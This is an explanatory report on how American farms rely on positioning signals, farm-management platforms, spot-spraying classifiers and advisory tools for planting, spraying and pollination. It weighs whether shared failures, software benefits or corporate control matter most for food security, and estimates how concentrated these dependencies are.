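# Dependence on software for crop, pest and pollination decisions, and the risk to food security

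## How software decides what to plant, spray and pollinate

Precision agriculture uses measurement and computation to treat each part of a field according to its condition, rather than treating the whole field alike as older practice did. Its tools include tractors that steer by satellite, maps of soil and past yield, sprayers with cameras, and programs that forecast weather, insect numbers or when an orchard will flower. About a quarter of US farms use precision agriculture, according to CSIS's *AI & Global Food Security*, a briefing from a Washington research institute, and larger farms are more likely to use it.

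Farms that work this way come to depend on their software, and many rely on the same satellites, vendors' servers and trained models. A fault in one of these could affect a lot of food production at once. How serious that is depends on what each piece of software does and how many decisions it leaves to the farmer.

### Four layers

The first step is to locate the tractor, which a receiver on its roof does using the arrival times of satellite signals. The signals come from global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), which include the American GPS and systems run by Europe, Russia and China. An uncorrected receiver can be wrong by metres, partly because the upper atmosphere delays the signals by a varying amount. A correction signal removes most of this error. Reference stations at known locations measure how far off their satellite-derived positions are, and the tractor subtracts the difference.

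*Impact of the Gannon Storm on corn production across the Midwestern USA* (Griffin, Knipp and colleagues, 2025) describes the satellite positioning services available to American farmers. WAAS, a free service that the Federal Aviation Administration built for aircraft, is accurate enough for mapping and spreading fertilizer. Subscription satellite services from machinery and positioning firms are more accurate. For errors under an inch, farmers use real-time kinematic correction (RTK), which reaches the tractor by radio from a single base station or over the mobile network from many. RTK also lets a machine return to the same row months later, which some crops need. Peanut growers, for example, must dig along the rows they planted in spring, and they lost 11% of the yield when they steered the digger by hand.

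In the machine control layer, computers on the tractor and the equipment it pulls use position to steer the wheels, set the speed of the seed meters, and open and close nozzles.

A farm-management platform is software that stores a farm's boundaries, yields and machine records, usually on the vendor's servers, and sends instructions to the equipment. One example is Operations Center, from the machinery maker Deere. Data moves in both directions while the machines are working, and Deere offers a satellite receiver on its combines so that the exchange can continue where mobile coverage is poor (John Deere, 2026).

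The model is the computation that produces a recommendation or decision. It can be a simple formula, a simulation of crop growth, an image classifier or a chatbot, and it can run on a distant server or inside the sprayer. These layers can fail separately. For example, if the model gets the seeding rate wrong, a planter will sow the wrong amount of seed even if its positioning is perfect.

### From forecast to planter

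A farmer planting maize (corn) in the American Midwest in April needs soil warm enough for the seed to sprout and dry enough to support the planting machine. A planting-date program combines the weather forecast with estimates of soil temperature and moisture to show which of the coming days look suitable.

The farmer also needs a prescription, a computed instruction on how much seed, fertilizer or pesticide to apply at each place in the field. *Variable Rate Technology for Precision Farming* (Adhikari, Jones and Sapkota, 2026) describes the usual steps. The farmer or an adviser gathers data such as soil samples, the soil's electrical conductivity, satellite or drone images and past yields, ties the data to locations and checks it. They then divide the field into zones, assign each zone a rate and export the map to the machine. Electric or hydraulic drives on the seed meters change the rate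 as the planter moves between zones. Other machines work without a map. They use sensors to measure the soil or crop as they pass and change the rate immediately, which gives finer detail but may force the driver to slow down.

Choosing the rate takes most of the judgement. This can be hard for nitrogen fertilizer, because the best rate can vary by more than 100% between fields and between years. Iowa State University's Iowa Nitrogen Initiative has run over 1,000 trials on private farms since 2022. Its free online tool, N-FACT, combines data from those trials with a crop simulation called APSIM. The user enters the location, crop rotation, nitrate left in the soil after the last harvest, planting date, maize and nitrogen prices, and rainfall over the growing season.

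Rainfall is a difficult input because nobody knows before planting how much will fall. Iowa Corn's *2026 June Stewardship Advocate* (2026) reports that the most profitable nitrogen rate in the Iowa trials averaged 196 pounds an acre in 2023, 226 in 2024 and 171 in 2025. It suggests that warm, wet weather in mid-season 2025 released extra nitrogen from the soil. Yet 44% of the nitrogen applications in the 2025 trials took place in the autumn, before the weather that would determine the best rate. No software could have narrowed the choice to 171 pounds that early, so N-FACT gives a range of rates with probabilities attached.

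Once the prescription is loaded, automated guidance steers the tractor along parallel passes, while the operator turns it at the field's edge and avoids obstacles. For decades, drivers steered the passes themselves, following a line that an arm on the planter scratched in the soil during the previous pass. Planters grew wider once guidance made this arm unnecessary, and common models now plant up to 48 rows and span up to 120 feet. A driver who loses guidance can often still plant, but the rows will be crooked and the gaps between passes uneven.

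Section control shuts off individual planter rows or spray nozzles over ground that needs no treatment or has already had it, while the rest of the machine keeps working. Griffin and colleagues call this task "infeasible for humans". Suppose a 16-row planter, with rows 30 inches apart, runs at a 45-degree angle into an already planted strip along the field's edge. Each row reaches the strip at a different moment. At 6.25 miles an hour, the 16 shut-offs must happen about a quarter of a second apart, at a boundary the driver cannot see because the seed is under the soil. Without section control, the driver can stop the whole planter at once, but this leaves a wedge of ground either planted twice or bare. Given the cost of seed, some farmers may prefer to wait for the satellite signal to return.

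Cameras can partly replace satellite guidance. The Western Producer describes a Deere system for model-year 2026 sprayers that keeps the wheels between crop rows by camera at up to 22 miles an hour, in plants as short as four inches. This method cannot guide the planter, because there are no rows to follow at planting.

### Finding pests and spraying weeds

Once the maize is up, scouts still walk the fields to find out what is attacking it, but monitoring services also use scent-baited traps, in which a camera photographs the catch and a model counts the insects. Degree-day models use temperature to estimate how far the insects have developed. For a species that needs at least 10°C to grow, a day averaging 20°C counts as ten degree-days, and its eggs hatch after a roughly constant total. The result is a date for scouting, or advice to spray once the count passes the economic threshold, the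 pest density at which treatment should begin to keep damage from exceeding the cost of control.

With weeds, a single machine can now do the finding and the killing in one pass. Weeds grow in patches, often over only 20 to 40% of a field, as Adhikari and colleagues note, so a sprayer that treats the whole field wastes much of its herbicide. Spot spraying means spraying only where cameras and a trained model detect a weed. In Deere's See & Spray system it works like this:

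1. Cameras on the boom, the long arm that carries the nozzles, photograph the ground. High Plains Journal's *John Deere customers use See & Spray technology across 5 million acres* gives the pace as more than 2,500 square feet a second, at up to 15 miles an hour.
2. An image model on the sprayer estimates, for each pixel, the probability that it belongs to a weed, to the crop or to neither.
3. The software compares the weed probability with a cut-off. Anything above the cut-off counts as a weed.
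4. The processor works out where the weed lies and opens every nozzle whose droplets can reach it.

The system can miss a weed or spray where there is none. Raising the cut-off makes missed weeds more likely and unnecessary spraying less likely. The operator adjusts the cut-off with a setting called spray sensitivity. In the 2022 software, the cut-off was 0.4 at the highest sensitivity, 0.7 at medium and 0.9 at the lowest (Avent, Norsworthy and colleagues, 2025, *Commercial sprayer efficiency for application success on targeted weeds*). At a cut-off of zero, the machine sprayed everything.

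To test the effect of the sprayer's sensitivity setting, researchers staked 7,971 individual weeds in maize, cotton and soybean fields in five states, added blue dye to the herbicide, and checked each plant for dye after spraying. Sensitivity mattered more than anything else they measured. For pigweeds (Palmer amaranth and waterhemp) an inch tall and wide, growing between soybean rows, the chance of being hit was 91.1% at the highest setting, 73.3% at medium and 53.2% at the lowest. Bigger weeds were more likely to be hit, and the crop made no significant difference. If anything, these figures overstate how well the classifier detects weeds, since some that it missed were hit by nozzles that had opened for a neighbouring weed. Three of the paper's twelve authors worked for Blue River Technology, the Deere subsidiary behind the system, though the results were unfavourable to its lower settings.

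The display in the cab gives the operator a scale from lowest to highest rather than these percentages, and software updates can change what each level means. Avent and colleagues propose letting the operator enter the size of the weeds instead, so that the machine could pick a cut-off with a more than 90% chance of hitting them.

When a sprayer wrongly detects a weed, the harm depends on the crop. In maize bred to tolerate the herbicide, the mistake wastes some chemical. In a crop without that tolerance, it can kill the plant, so designers plan for it. *Autonomous Agricultural Tractor* (2026) describes a prototype for rice paddies whose detector keeps any candidate weed scoring above 0.15 and any candidate rice plant scoring above 0.25. Both cut-offs are low so that the detector overlooks little, and a further program discards false alarms before any nozzle opens. The reasoning is that missing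 a weed can be corrected, but a rice plant the detector misses gets sprayed with herbicide.

At least one long trial has tested whether missing a weed is a recoverable mistake. *Weed population impacts using targeted herbicide applications with a precision sprayer* (Avent, Norsworthy and colleagues, 2025) reports on soybean plots in Arkansas that were given the same treatment for three years: spraying the whole plot, or spot spraying at the highest or lowest sensitivity. At the lowest sensitivity, weed density rose from 867 plants a hectare to 2,870 and then to 11,300. It did not rise significantly under the other two treatments. The lowest setting was also the cheapest, at $119 a hectare against $141 for the highest and $227 for spraying everything, and its plots yielded the most soybeans, though the researchers could only guess why. A farmer judging by the accounts would therefore have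 seen three good years while the weeds multiplied. The trial covered one site and one herbicide programme, and Blue River partly funded it. Seed may also have drifted between plots, but drift is hard to accept as the explanation for a thirteenfold rise when neighbouring plots showed nothing similar.

### Informing, recommending and acting

At harvest, a yield monitor on the combine records how much grain came from each part of the field and sends the record to the platform, which uses it for next year's prescription. The record also feeds a newer kind of product, an assistant called JD that answers questions about a farm's own data. Deere began a staged release of JD inside Operations Center on 1 September 2026. Reichenberger watched a demonstration, described in *Deere launches Into AI Race With 'JD'* (2026), in which someone asked why a field had more weeds than usual and JD listed five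 possible causes. JD runs on a large language model whose maker Deere would not name.

The first version of JD provides information but cannot make decisions or operate anything in the cab. Deere's staff told Reichenberger that they would like it to draw up work plans and field boundaries later. JD already comes close to making recommendations. One of the sample questions that John Deere (2026) offers is when to harvest, based on past trends, and an answer to that is effectively advice.

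N-FACT recommends a nitrogen rate to farmers. The Iowa Department of Agriculture's *Secretary Naig Encourages Farmers to Use N-FACT Tool* (2025) described that rate as "optimal", which is more confident than the tool's own ranges support. But a farmer has to choose a rate and enter it into a machine before any nitrogen is applied, so there is time to compare the recommendation with last year's rate or a neighbour's, or to ignore it.

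Deere announced See & Spray Gen 2 in January 2026 for model-year 2027 sprayers. The operator drives and chooses the settings, but nobody approves each nozzle opening. At 15 miles an hour the boom moves forward 22 feet every second, so the operator can change the settings or switch the system off but cannot check individual decisions. DTN/Progressive Farmer's *Deere Introduces See & Spray Gen 2* (2026) lists wheat, barley, canola, peanuts and sugar beets as additions to the original maize, soybeans and cotton. Deere also has some control, because spraying in a growing crop requires a renewable software licence, according to John Deere's *See & Spray Gen 2*, while spraying bare fallow fields costs nothing extra.

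These products also share data. From 2027 the sprayer's cameras can stream maps of weed pressure to Operations Center as standard, and JD uses such maps in its answers. A weed that the classifier fails to recognise could then be missing from both the map and JD's advice.

### Days and weeks that do not come back

Delays caused by software failures are harder to make up in farming than in banking, where payments can usually be processed the next day, because each farm job has to be done within a limited period. For planting maize, that period is a few weeks. Griffin and colleagues use estimates in which maize planted in the week ending 12 May can still give 98% of its potential yield if the farmer harvests in the second half of October. The figure falls to 94%, 84% and 74% for planting in each of the next three weeks. Other estimates from Illinois fall more slowly, from 95% for planting on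 10 May to 85% on 31 May. Part of the difference arises because only the first set allows for the difficulty of harvesting a late crop in time.

A farmer also cannot simply plant faster. The acres a planter covers in an hour equal its speed in miles an hour, times its width in feet, times the share of time and width it uses, divided by 8.25. A 12-row planter 30 feet wide, moving at 6.25 miles an hour with 70% efficiency, plants 15.9 acres an hour. It would need 63 hours to plant a 1,000-acre farm, or a little over six ten-hour days. In a wet spring, six dry days may take two or three weeks to arrive, so a software fault that stops planting for a day uses up one of the few dry days available.

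The spraying window can be shorter still. Young Palmer amaranth grows up to 29 centimetres a week, and glufosinate, a common herbicide for crops that tolerate it, controls weeds poorly once they pass about 8 centimetres. The label requires at least seven days between treatments in maize, and the usual advice is to wait two weeks. If the cameras miss a seedling on the first pass, it may be too tall for glufosinate to control well by the time the farmer can legally spray again.

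California almond orchards have the tightest schedule. Most almond varieties set nuts only when insects bring pollen from a different variety, and the trees flower in February, when few wild insects are about. Growers therefore rely on managed pollination, the hiring and placing of bee colonies (or, occasionally, machines) to pollinate a crop. They commonly book about two hives an acre months ahead, and beekeepers truck them in shortly before the flowers open. The software involved includes bloom models, which predict the flowering date from winter cold and later warmth, and booking or mapping programs, which match hives to blocks of trees. Sensors in some hives monitor the colonies.

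The main bloom lasts two or three weeks, and a single flower can take pollen for only a few days. Honeybees mostly stay in the hive when it is cold, wet or windy, so two weeks of bloom may include only a few good days for flying. If the forecast is a week late and the hives arrive after the first flowers have faded, those flowers produce no nuts, and the tree does not bloom again until the following February.

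## Three views of the dependence

When hives arrive late, one grower loses part of one harvest. The larger worry about farm software is that thousands of growers could suffer the same loss in the same season, and people disagree about how seriously to take this. Some researchers think that farms using the same software have the same points of failure. Many manufacturers and agronomists think the software prevents more losses than it causes. Farmers' organisations and food-policy groups tend to think the main problem is who controls it.

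These positions are compatible, since someone could believe that software improves the average harvest, makes a very bad year more likely, and is run by the wrong companies.

### Shared points of failure

Tzachor and colleagues made the case for worrying about shared failures in a 2022 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, draw on it in an expert assessment for Germany's informatics society. Put together, the argument goes like this:

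1. As precision agriculture comes to need AI, commercial farms will rely on a few platforms, because these are the easiest to get.
2. An error in one of those platforms, or an attack on it, can reach every farm that uses it.
3. Automated systems that react to one another can turn a small fault into a large one before anyone steps in.
4. Farmers who rely on software for years lose other ways of working, so they cope badly when it fails.

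The conclusion is that a single event could damage crops over a very large area, which an ordinary farm accident cannot do.

The 2022 article describes both an attack and an accident. In the attack, someone locks up a platform with ransomware, floods it with traffic until it stops responding, or interferes with self-driving tractors and sprayers. Criminals had already attacked a meat processor and a grain cooperative in 2021. In the accident, farmers grow a single variety over a large area and let the same algorithms water, fertilize and inspect it. The model mistakenly applies too much fertilizer everywhere, which damages soil life and could make yields fail on a large scale. Tzachor and colleagues think poorly calibrated sensors could do the same. That seems less likely, since a faulty sensor usually affects only one machine, while a mistake in a model is present on all of them.

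The idea of a fast cascade is the most speculative part. It comes from flash crashes in financial markets, when trading programs react to one another and prices collapse too quickly for people to intervene. Tzachor and colleagues think the risk of something similar may grow as software spreads through farming and the supply chain, but they do not describe a particular cascade on farms. Errors could plausibly spread through shared data. For example, if a sprayer misses a weed, the platform's advice might leave it out too. But that would take days or weeks, and a farmer walking the field might well notice.

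The article's idea of a platform is also a problem for its argument. Its examples are TensorFlow and PyTorch, free libraries that programmers use to build models. A sprayer does not contact either while it works, so it would not stop if their websites went down, although a flaw in a library could still end up in many products. The argument is stronger for systems that farms use in real time, such as correction signals and vendors' servers, and for models that a vendor updates on all its machines at once.

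These are all scenarios, and the article includes no measurements of how much cropland depends on any one platform, how often platforms fail or how much food would be lost if one failed. It shows how a disaster might happen, but without those measurements it can't show how likely one is. Their absence was reasonable in 2022, when the technology was only starting to spread.

The evidence for lost resilience is the judgement of two experts interviewed by Schön and colleagues, one on biodiversity data and the other on food and water security policy. The food-security expert thought that relying too heavily on any single technique makes a farmer less resilient, because resilience comes from having a variety of crops and methods to turn to. Farmers might unlearn traditional techniques and then suffer if the tool became unavailable. The expert also worried that a "bad actor" could make small changes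 to a model so that it gave bad advice, but called AI on existing farm machinery a "huge, huge sort of lever" for saving labour.

Schön and colleagues say they used the interviews to illustrate their framework, not as primary evidence. The mechanism is still believable. For example, a driver who remembers how to steer without satellites may now own a planter that lacks the arm for marking the next pass.

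Individual farmers are also poorly placed to deal with a shared risk. Carleton University's *Cybersecurity and Food-System Resilience in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* points out that Canada's farmers are private operators who collectively function as critical infrastructure, and that most lack the resources to assess risks at the digital service providers they depend on. A farmer can buy a spare receiver but can't find out how many neighbours would stop work on the same day if a shared service failed, and has little reason to try.

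### Protection on balance

The case for automation starts with human error. People get tired, miss weeds, spray on the wrong day and overlap their passes, and no driver can match automatic section control at the edge of a field. If software prevents the losses these errors cause, every year and on every farm that uses it, it would have to fail badly or often to do more harm than good.

Sparrow, Howard and Degeling (2021), in *Managing the risks of artificial intelligence in agriculture*, set out most of the benefits that supporters expect. Software can direct water, fertilizer and pesticide to where they do the most good, so farmers produce more with less. Better forecasts of weather and of pest and disease outbreaks would give farmers more time to act. Robots could do work that farms cannot find people to do, and some might destroy weeds without herbicide.

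Sparrow and colleagues nevertheless spend more of their paper on the risks because, they argue, companies already have strong incentives to pursue the benefits, while avoiding the risks may require people to act in the collective interest. But they also count failing to secure the benefits as a risk. This matters to supporters of automation because it means refusing the software is not automatically the cautious choice.

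Sparrow and colleagues admitted in 2021 that most of these benefits were still theoretical. Some have since been shown in practice. In the Arkansas trial by Avent and colleagues, spot spraying at the highest sensitivity cost much less than spraying whole plots, without a significant rise in weeds.

The evidence is thinner for farming as a whole. Inside Climate News' *The Farming Industry Has Embraced ‘Precision Agriculture’ and AI* describes a January 2026 review that found some evidence that precision agriculture reduces fertilizer use. But the review concluded that environmental claims in general were "not fully tested nor supported by evidence". The HEAL Food Alliance, an American advocacy group, points out that the use of both pesticide and fertilizer has risen since precision agriculture began. Use might have risen faster without the tools, so the rise does not show that they failed,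 but it does mean that nobody can assume a whole country saves as much as a trial plot. The food-security expert whom Schön and colleagues interviewed thought that greater efficiency could even encourage overproduction.

Supporters also doubt that farms using the same software would all fail alike. The academics Hedden and Raghavan have defended shared algorithms more generally. Farms differ in their soils, crops and planting dates. Two farmers who use N-FACT, the Iowa nitrogen tool, on the same morning can get different rates for their fields. A positioning failure in late April would come during maize planting in Iowa but during harvest in Argentina. These differences should keep any one fault from doing the same damage everywhere, although they offer less protection if the fault is in the part of the calculation that every farm shares.

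Some security specialists are fairly reassuring about the worst case. In *After the freezer hacks*, written after a wave of cyberattacks on supermarket refrigeration in Europe, Morrison (2026) describes many weak points in farming's connected equipment, cloud platforms and ageing control systems, but judges that a single incident is unlikely to cause systemic food shortages. The exceptions are attacks at critical periods or on shared technologies, which could disrupt supply significantly. These exceptions are large, because planting is a critical period and a correction signal is a shared technology. A reader could therefore accept Morrison's assessment and still share most of the worries that Tzachor and colleagues raise.

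Another part of the case is that autonomy transforms farming while keeping farmers in control, a view Kreutzer (2026) presents in the opinion article *The rise of the autonomous farm*. The claim fits Deere's assistant JD, which so far only answers questions. It is harder to accept for a spot sprayer, which opens its nozzles too fast for anyone to check.

The claim behind all of this is that the world needs more food. It will have about 2 billion more people to feed by 2050. In 2025, 154 winners of the Nobel and World Food prizes called for "substantial, not just incremental, leaps in food production", and for policies on AI and genetics to help achieve them. Farmers' representatives can be more guarded. In 2024, Zippy Duvall, who leads the American Farm Bureau Federation, the largest US farm lobby, described its AI policy as "a cautious approach". Inside Climate News, which reports both statements,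 also notes that farms already produce enough to feed everyone and that hunger today is largely a matter of access and distribution. Higher yields would therefore help, but they would not by themselves feed the people who are hungry now.

### Control as the problem

Some critics would object to the software even if it ran for years without a fault. The International Panel of Experts on Sustainable Food Systems (IPES-Food), a think tank based in Brussels, published the report *Head In The Cloud* in February 2026. *Farming by algorithm*, the press release for the report, describes an alliance between agribusiness and technology companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Alibaba. The panel argues that farming decisions increasingly pass through proprietary algorithms that farmers cannot inspect, while the companies collect data from farms and profit from it. Nettie Wiebe, a farmer and a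 member of the panel, says that when farmers lose control of their data and decisions, "we lose control over our farms".

Their premises are that a vendor can lock the machine, holds the data and often sells the products its software recommends. If all three are true, the company can shape what happens on a farm without owning any land, and the farmer has little power to object.

Farm machines can be locked remotely. AgWeb's *Protect Your Farm* recounts that in 2022, after thieves took tractors and combines from a Ukrainian dealership and moved them 700 miles to Chechnya, someone disabled the machines from a distance, using the same software that normally helps to diagnose faults and lets farmers track their equipment. Critics are bothered that such a switch exists and that the farmer does not control it, though few people would complain about stopping thieves. Repair campaigners object on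 similar grounds to software that prevents owners from fixing their own machines.

In *Commons to Code*, Rosado and Vogliano trace how farm data is collected and used. They work for ETC Group, which campaigns on technology and corporate power, and their example is Climate FieldView, the farm-management platform of the seed and pesticide company Bayer. Sensors and machines record the state of the soil and crop, and the platform records how the farmer uses it. The data goes to a commercial cloud, where models turn it into recommendations. Afterwards the company can use the same data to train other models, sell it to insurers or food processors, or build financial products such as carbon credits on it. Rosado and Vogliano cite an estimate that farming generated 18 gigabytes of data per hectare by 2020, up from a few megabytes in 2004.

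Bayer therefore advises farmers through FieldView and also sells products they might buy as a result. Friends of the Earth Europe (2025) gives another example, YaraPlus, a crop-nutrition tool that the fertilizer maker Yara offers with Deere. Rosado and Vogliano say that decisions on such platforms often favour certain brands of seed or pesticide. The incentive is obvious, but it does not show how much the advice changes. Measuring that would require comparing FieldView's recommendations with those of an adviser who has nothing to sell, or with yields from trial plots. Rosado and Vogliano work from press releases, policy documents, market reports and academic literature, which are better suited to showing how the business works than to measuring bad advice.

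Leaving a platform may also be difficult. In *Big Tech leave poor farmers sidelined in AI revolution*, Lim Li Ching, co-chair of IPES-Food, warns of "technological lock-ins" and says the tools depend on constant connectivity and subscriptions, which most smallholders cannot get. Where the tools are available, governments may help farmers pay for them. A February 2026 draft of the US Farm Bill would treat precision agriculture as a conservation measure and cover up to 90% of a farmer's costs, according to Inside Climate News. The subsidy would make the tools affordable for more farms, but critics fear it would also tie more farms to the same companies.

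The critics do not all agree about whether the data itself is part of the problem. In *Is Data the Master's Tool?*, Raj Patel, a member of IPES-Food who helped with its report, describes the business model this way: "The farmer gets a recommendation; the company gets a market." But he thinks farm data could be put to a different use, as the railway was in Dharmaj, the village in Gujarat where his family has land. Under British rule, the railway carried tobacco to Bombay. Later, a dairy cooperative that local farmers founded in 1946, now the food brand Amul, sent its milk there on the same lines. Similarly, soil measurements that a company collected to sell fertilizer could also show that a field needs none, if someone else owned the platform and asked a different question. Morgan Ody, who coordinates the peasant movement La Via Campesina, has argued to Patel that such data may be beyond rescue,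 and he says he is still unsure.

These critics want different remedies than people who worry about outages do. The recommendations in Knowledge4Policy's *Head In The Cloud* (2026), a European Commission summary of the report, include stronger antitrust enforcement, changes to intellectual property law for machinery and algorithms, and support for cooperatives that hold data in common. A backup satellite signal would not address these critics' complaints, and a platform owned by a farmers' cooperative could still crash on every member's farm at once.

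The argument is weakest in linking control to food supply. Pat Mooney, another member of the panel, says that proprietary platforms reduce the diversity of farming and lengthen supply chains when the world's food security is already uncertain. IPES-Food also warns of rising debt and the loss of farms. Both would seriously harm farmers but would not necessarily reduce the food supply, because when a farm goes bankrupt a neighbour often takes over the land and may grow just as much on it. Lim herself told Inside Climate News that new technology could be critical for producing more food; her concern is who governs it and who benefits.

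### Where the views part

People who fear shared failures and people who fear corporate control both assume that many farms depend on a few companies or signals. Tractor sales are a poor measure of how concentrated the decisions are, because farms with different makes of tractor may use the same correction signal, and farmers on the same platform may ignore most of its advice.

The risk to food security depends partly on whether the software fails on many farms at once. Suppose, for illustration, that every farm in a country uses software that fails once in 20 years, and that a farm loses 20% of its crop when it does. The average loss is 1% a year. If the farms fail at different times, the country loses about that much every year, which few people would notice. If they all fail together, it loses nothing for 19 years and then 20% of its crop in one season. Two people could agree on these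 figures and still disagree about whether the software is safe, because one cares about the average loss and the other about the worst year. The answer also depends on whether farmers have another way of doing the work and can start using it before the season has passed.

*Are errors shared?* A model can give wrong advice on thousands of farms while the software runs normally. Many of the mistakes will cancel out in the total harvest if it sets nitrogen too high in some fields and too low in others, but they will add up if it is wrong in the same direction everywhere. In that case, a farmer who compares results with a neighbour using the same software may notice nothing wrong.

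*Are the objectives wrong?* Software can also work exactly as intended and still be designed for the wrong goal. Supporters of automation expect farmers to abandon a tool that loses them money, but the lowest spray setting in the Arkansas trial looked profitable while the weeds multiplied. Critics of corporate control suspect that vendors choose goals that help their own sales.

*Is attack practical?* A researcher who breaks into one tractor has shown that it has a flaw, but to threaten a harvest, an attacker would have to reach many machines during the few weeks that matter and do lasting damage before the vendor could repair it.

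Grain stocks and imports could make up for some of a lost harvest. Livestock eat much of the maize, some of which could feed people instead, and farmers elsewhere may plant more when prices rise. The same loss might slightly raise the price of bread in a rich country but leave people hungry in a poor one that depends on imports. The size of the loss the food system could absorb matters to all three views, as does who would go without food if the loss were larger.

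## How concentrated the decisions are

Public figures show that many farms depend on a few suppliers for satellite positioning and spray drones. Guided tractors all rely on the same few satellite systems, and one Chinese company, DJI, makes most of the spray drones on American farms. The figures usually show how many farms use correction signals, platforms and advisory models, but not which suppliers they use.

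Measuring each layer separately makes sense because a farm can have plenty of choice in one and none in another. A maize grower may get advice from a cooperative's agronomist, a seed dealer, N-FACT and a neighbour, but still rely on a single correction signal to steer the tractor.

### Satellites and correction signals

Griffin and colleagues, citing the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), write that farmers use automated guidance on 72% of US planted acreage. This looks like a mistake, because the report they cite, from the USDA's Economic Research Service, gives 72.9% for sorghum alone, in 2019. The service's *Most row crop acreage is now managed using auto-steer and guidance systems* lists lower figures for the bigger crops: 58.4% of maize acres in 2016, 55.9% of winter wheat in 2017, 54.5% of soybeans in 2018 and 64.5% of cotton in 2019. Weighting those four by acres planted in 2024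 gives an average of about 57%.

Use has almost certainly grown since then, but the newer official figures count farms instead of acres. In 2023, 52% of midsize farms and 70% of large crop farms used automatic steering, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Precision agriculture use increases with farm size and varies widely by technology* (2024). Farmers Hot Line's *CNH Report Finds Precision Tech Gains Ground* (2026) describes a May 2026 survey that found guidance on 89% of farms, but the survey covered only 217 farmers and was run by CNH, a machinery maker that sells the equipment. A cautious estimate is that satellites now guide machines on well over half of American field crops.

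Concentration in the market for correction signals is harder to judge. Griffin and colleagues list twelve paid services under four brands (Deere, Trimble, Case IH and OmniSTAR) but give no market shares, so we can't tell from the list whether one brand serves most guided tractors.

The services are also less independent than their number suggests. NovAtel, for example, makes the receivers for Case IH as well as receivers that can use OmniSTAR. Some network services simulate a nearby base station using reference stations in a network that a US government agency manages. All the services correct signals from the same four satellite systems. A receiver that can use several of these systems has some protection if one fails, but much less against a disturbance in the upper atmosphere, which all the signals cross. Such a disturbance interrupted planting in May 2024.

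### What an engaged acre is

Deere told analysts in August 2026 that its platform, Operations Center, had more than 520 million "engaged acres" and nearly 1.2 million connected machines, according to AgNavigator's *John Deere's Q3 2026 results* (2026). John Deere's *Tech@Work* (2024) defines an engaged acre as one with at least one machine pass recorded on the platform in the past 12 months. A single harvest with the yield monitor running is enough, even if the farmer chose the seed, fertilizer rate and spraying date without opening the platform.

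Deere also has a stricter category, "highly engaged" acres. In John Deere's *Business Impact Report 2025* (2025), these made up 147 million of nearly 500 million acres, or about 30%. In August 2026 they came to 190 million, or 37% of the total, so farmers seem to be using the platform more intensively. But even on a highly engaged acre, the farmer may make every decision and use the software to keep track of them.

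Deere's totals for engaged acres do not give its market share. American farmers planted about 240 million acres of maize, soybeans, wheat, cotton, rice, peanuts and sugar beet in 2024, so more than half of Deere's 520 million engaged acres must be in other countries or under other crops. *Tech@Work* places all 329 million acres engaged in 2022 in the United States, which is hard to reconcile with those plantings.

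The area on which Deere's software makes decisions by itself is far smaller. Farmers used See & Spray on 5 million acres in 2025 (John Deere, 2025), about 1% of the engaged acres. That share is likely to rise, because a third of the Deere sprayers that North American customers ordered in 2026 had the system, nearly twice the previous level. The system will take longer to reach a third of the sprayers in use, since most farmers do not buy a new one every year.

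Other companies' platforms also hold farm data. CropLife magazine and Purdue University regularly survey American retailers of seed, fertilizer and pesticide. In CropLife's *Precision Ag's Changing Landscape* (2026), 96 of these dealers estimated for the first time that farmers in their areas use cloud storage of farm data on half or more of the acres, nearly double the 2020 level. The published results do not break down those acres by company.

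Even if most farms used one platform, they would not necessarily get the same advice. An agronomist can work out a prescription in a different program and use John Deere's Operations Center only to send it to the tractor. An outage on a dominant platform could therefore stop work on many farms at once, even if their recommendations came from unrelated sources. To know whether farms get the same advice, we would need to know how many prescriptions each model produces, and vendors don't publish those figures.

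### How often farmers follow the software

No public survey seems to count how often farmers accept, change or ignore what the software recommends, which would be the most direct evidence. In the closest one, Purdue University (2020) surveyed 800 maize and soybean farms of at least 1,000 acres to learn how much data software influences decisions about seed, nutrients and chemicals. Influence is a loose measure, because a farmer who halved a recommended rate was influenced by the software but did not follow it.

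Dealers provide some indirect evidence, because they often apply the products they sell. In Erickson and Lowenberg-DeBoer (2025), in *2025 Precision Agriculture Dealership Survey*, dealers said they applied 78% of the fertilizer they sold and 51% of the pesticides. They also reported which technologies they used on the land they sprayed:

| Technology | Share of acres sprayed by dealers, 2025 |
|---|---|
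| Automatic steering | 85% |
| Automatic control of boom sections or nozzles | 76% |
| Variable-rate prescription map | 37% |

On most of this land, software steered the sprayer and shut off the nozzles but did not use a map to vary the dose from place to place. Where there was a map, a person may have drawn or corrected it. Machine vision was even less common, used in 7% of the dealers' herbicide applications, and only 17% of dealers used models that predict pest infestations.

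Farmers may be relying less on software to set seed and fertilizer rates. Dealers surveyed by CropLife reported in 2026 that farmers were using variable-rate seeding on fewer acres than before, and that variable-rate fertilizer had been used on less than half of acres for several years. The dealers who respond change each year and are estimating what their customers do, so a change of a few percentage points means little. But the decline has continued over several surveys, which doesn't fit the assumption that farmers hand over more decisions every year. American farmers have been slower to let software set rates than to let it steer and keep records.

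A farmer who doesn't use software may still depend on an adviser whom many neighbours also use. Dealers in Erickson and Lowenberg-DeBoer's survey each treated 330,000 acres on average, counting repeat passes, so an agronomist at one dealership can affect more land than a little-used program can. Dealers are also merging. The share of respondents whose company had six or more outlets was 36% in 2005, about half in 2015 and 79% in 2025. The 2025 figure is probably too high, because that year's categories add up to 118%. Scaling them to total 100% gives about two-thirds, which is still a large increase.

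### Spray drones and the removal of a supplier

Spray drones are the clearest case of a dominant supplier. DJI estimated in 2024 that it had made about four in five of the spray drones on US farms, according to *Made in America* (2026). The American Spray Drone Coalition, a trade group, told the Commerce Department that an immediate ban on Chinese drones, components and companies would remove 90% of the US supply, according to AgFunderNews' *DJI report charts rapid rise in global adoption of ag spray drones* (2025). Both were arguing against restrictions and so had a reason to make the share sound large, but their estimates are fairly close.

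About 400,000 DJI spray drones were in use worldwide at the end of 2024, a third more than a year earlier. In the United States, 27% of the dealers in the 2025 survey offered to apply products by drone.

The US government is now trying to remove this supplier through the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must approve equipment that transmits by radio, including drones, before companies can sell it. In December 2025, the FCC added all foreign-made drones and their critical components to a list of equipment it considers a security risk. New foreign models could no longer get approval, but companies could still sell models that already had it. The FCC later exempted some drones and parts made outside China, and in July 2026 it said it would extend those exemptions to January 2028, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US tentatively decides to ban imports of some military-grade drones*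 (2026). DJI sued over the import ban in February.

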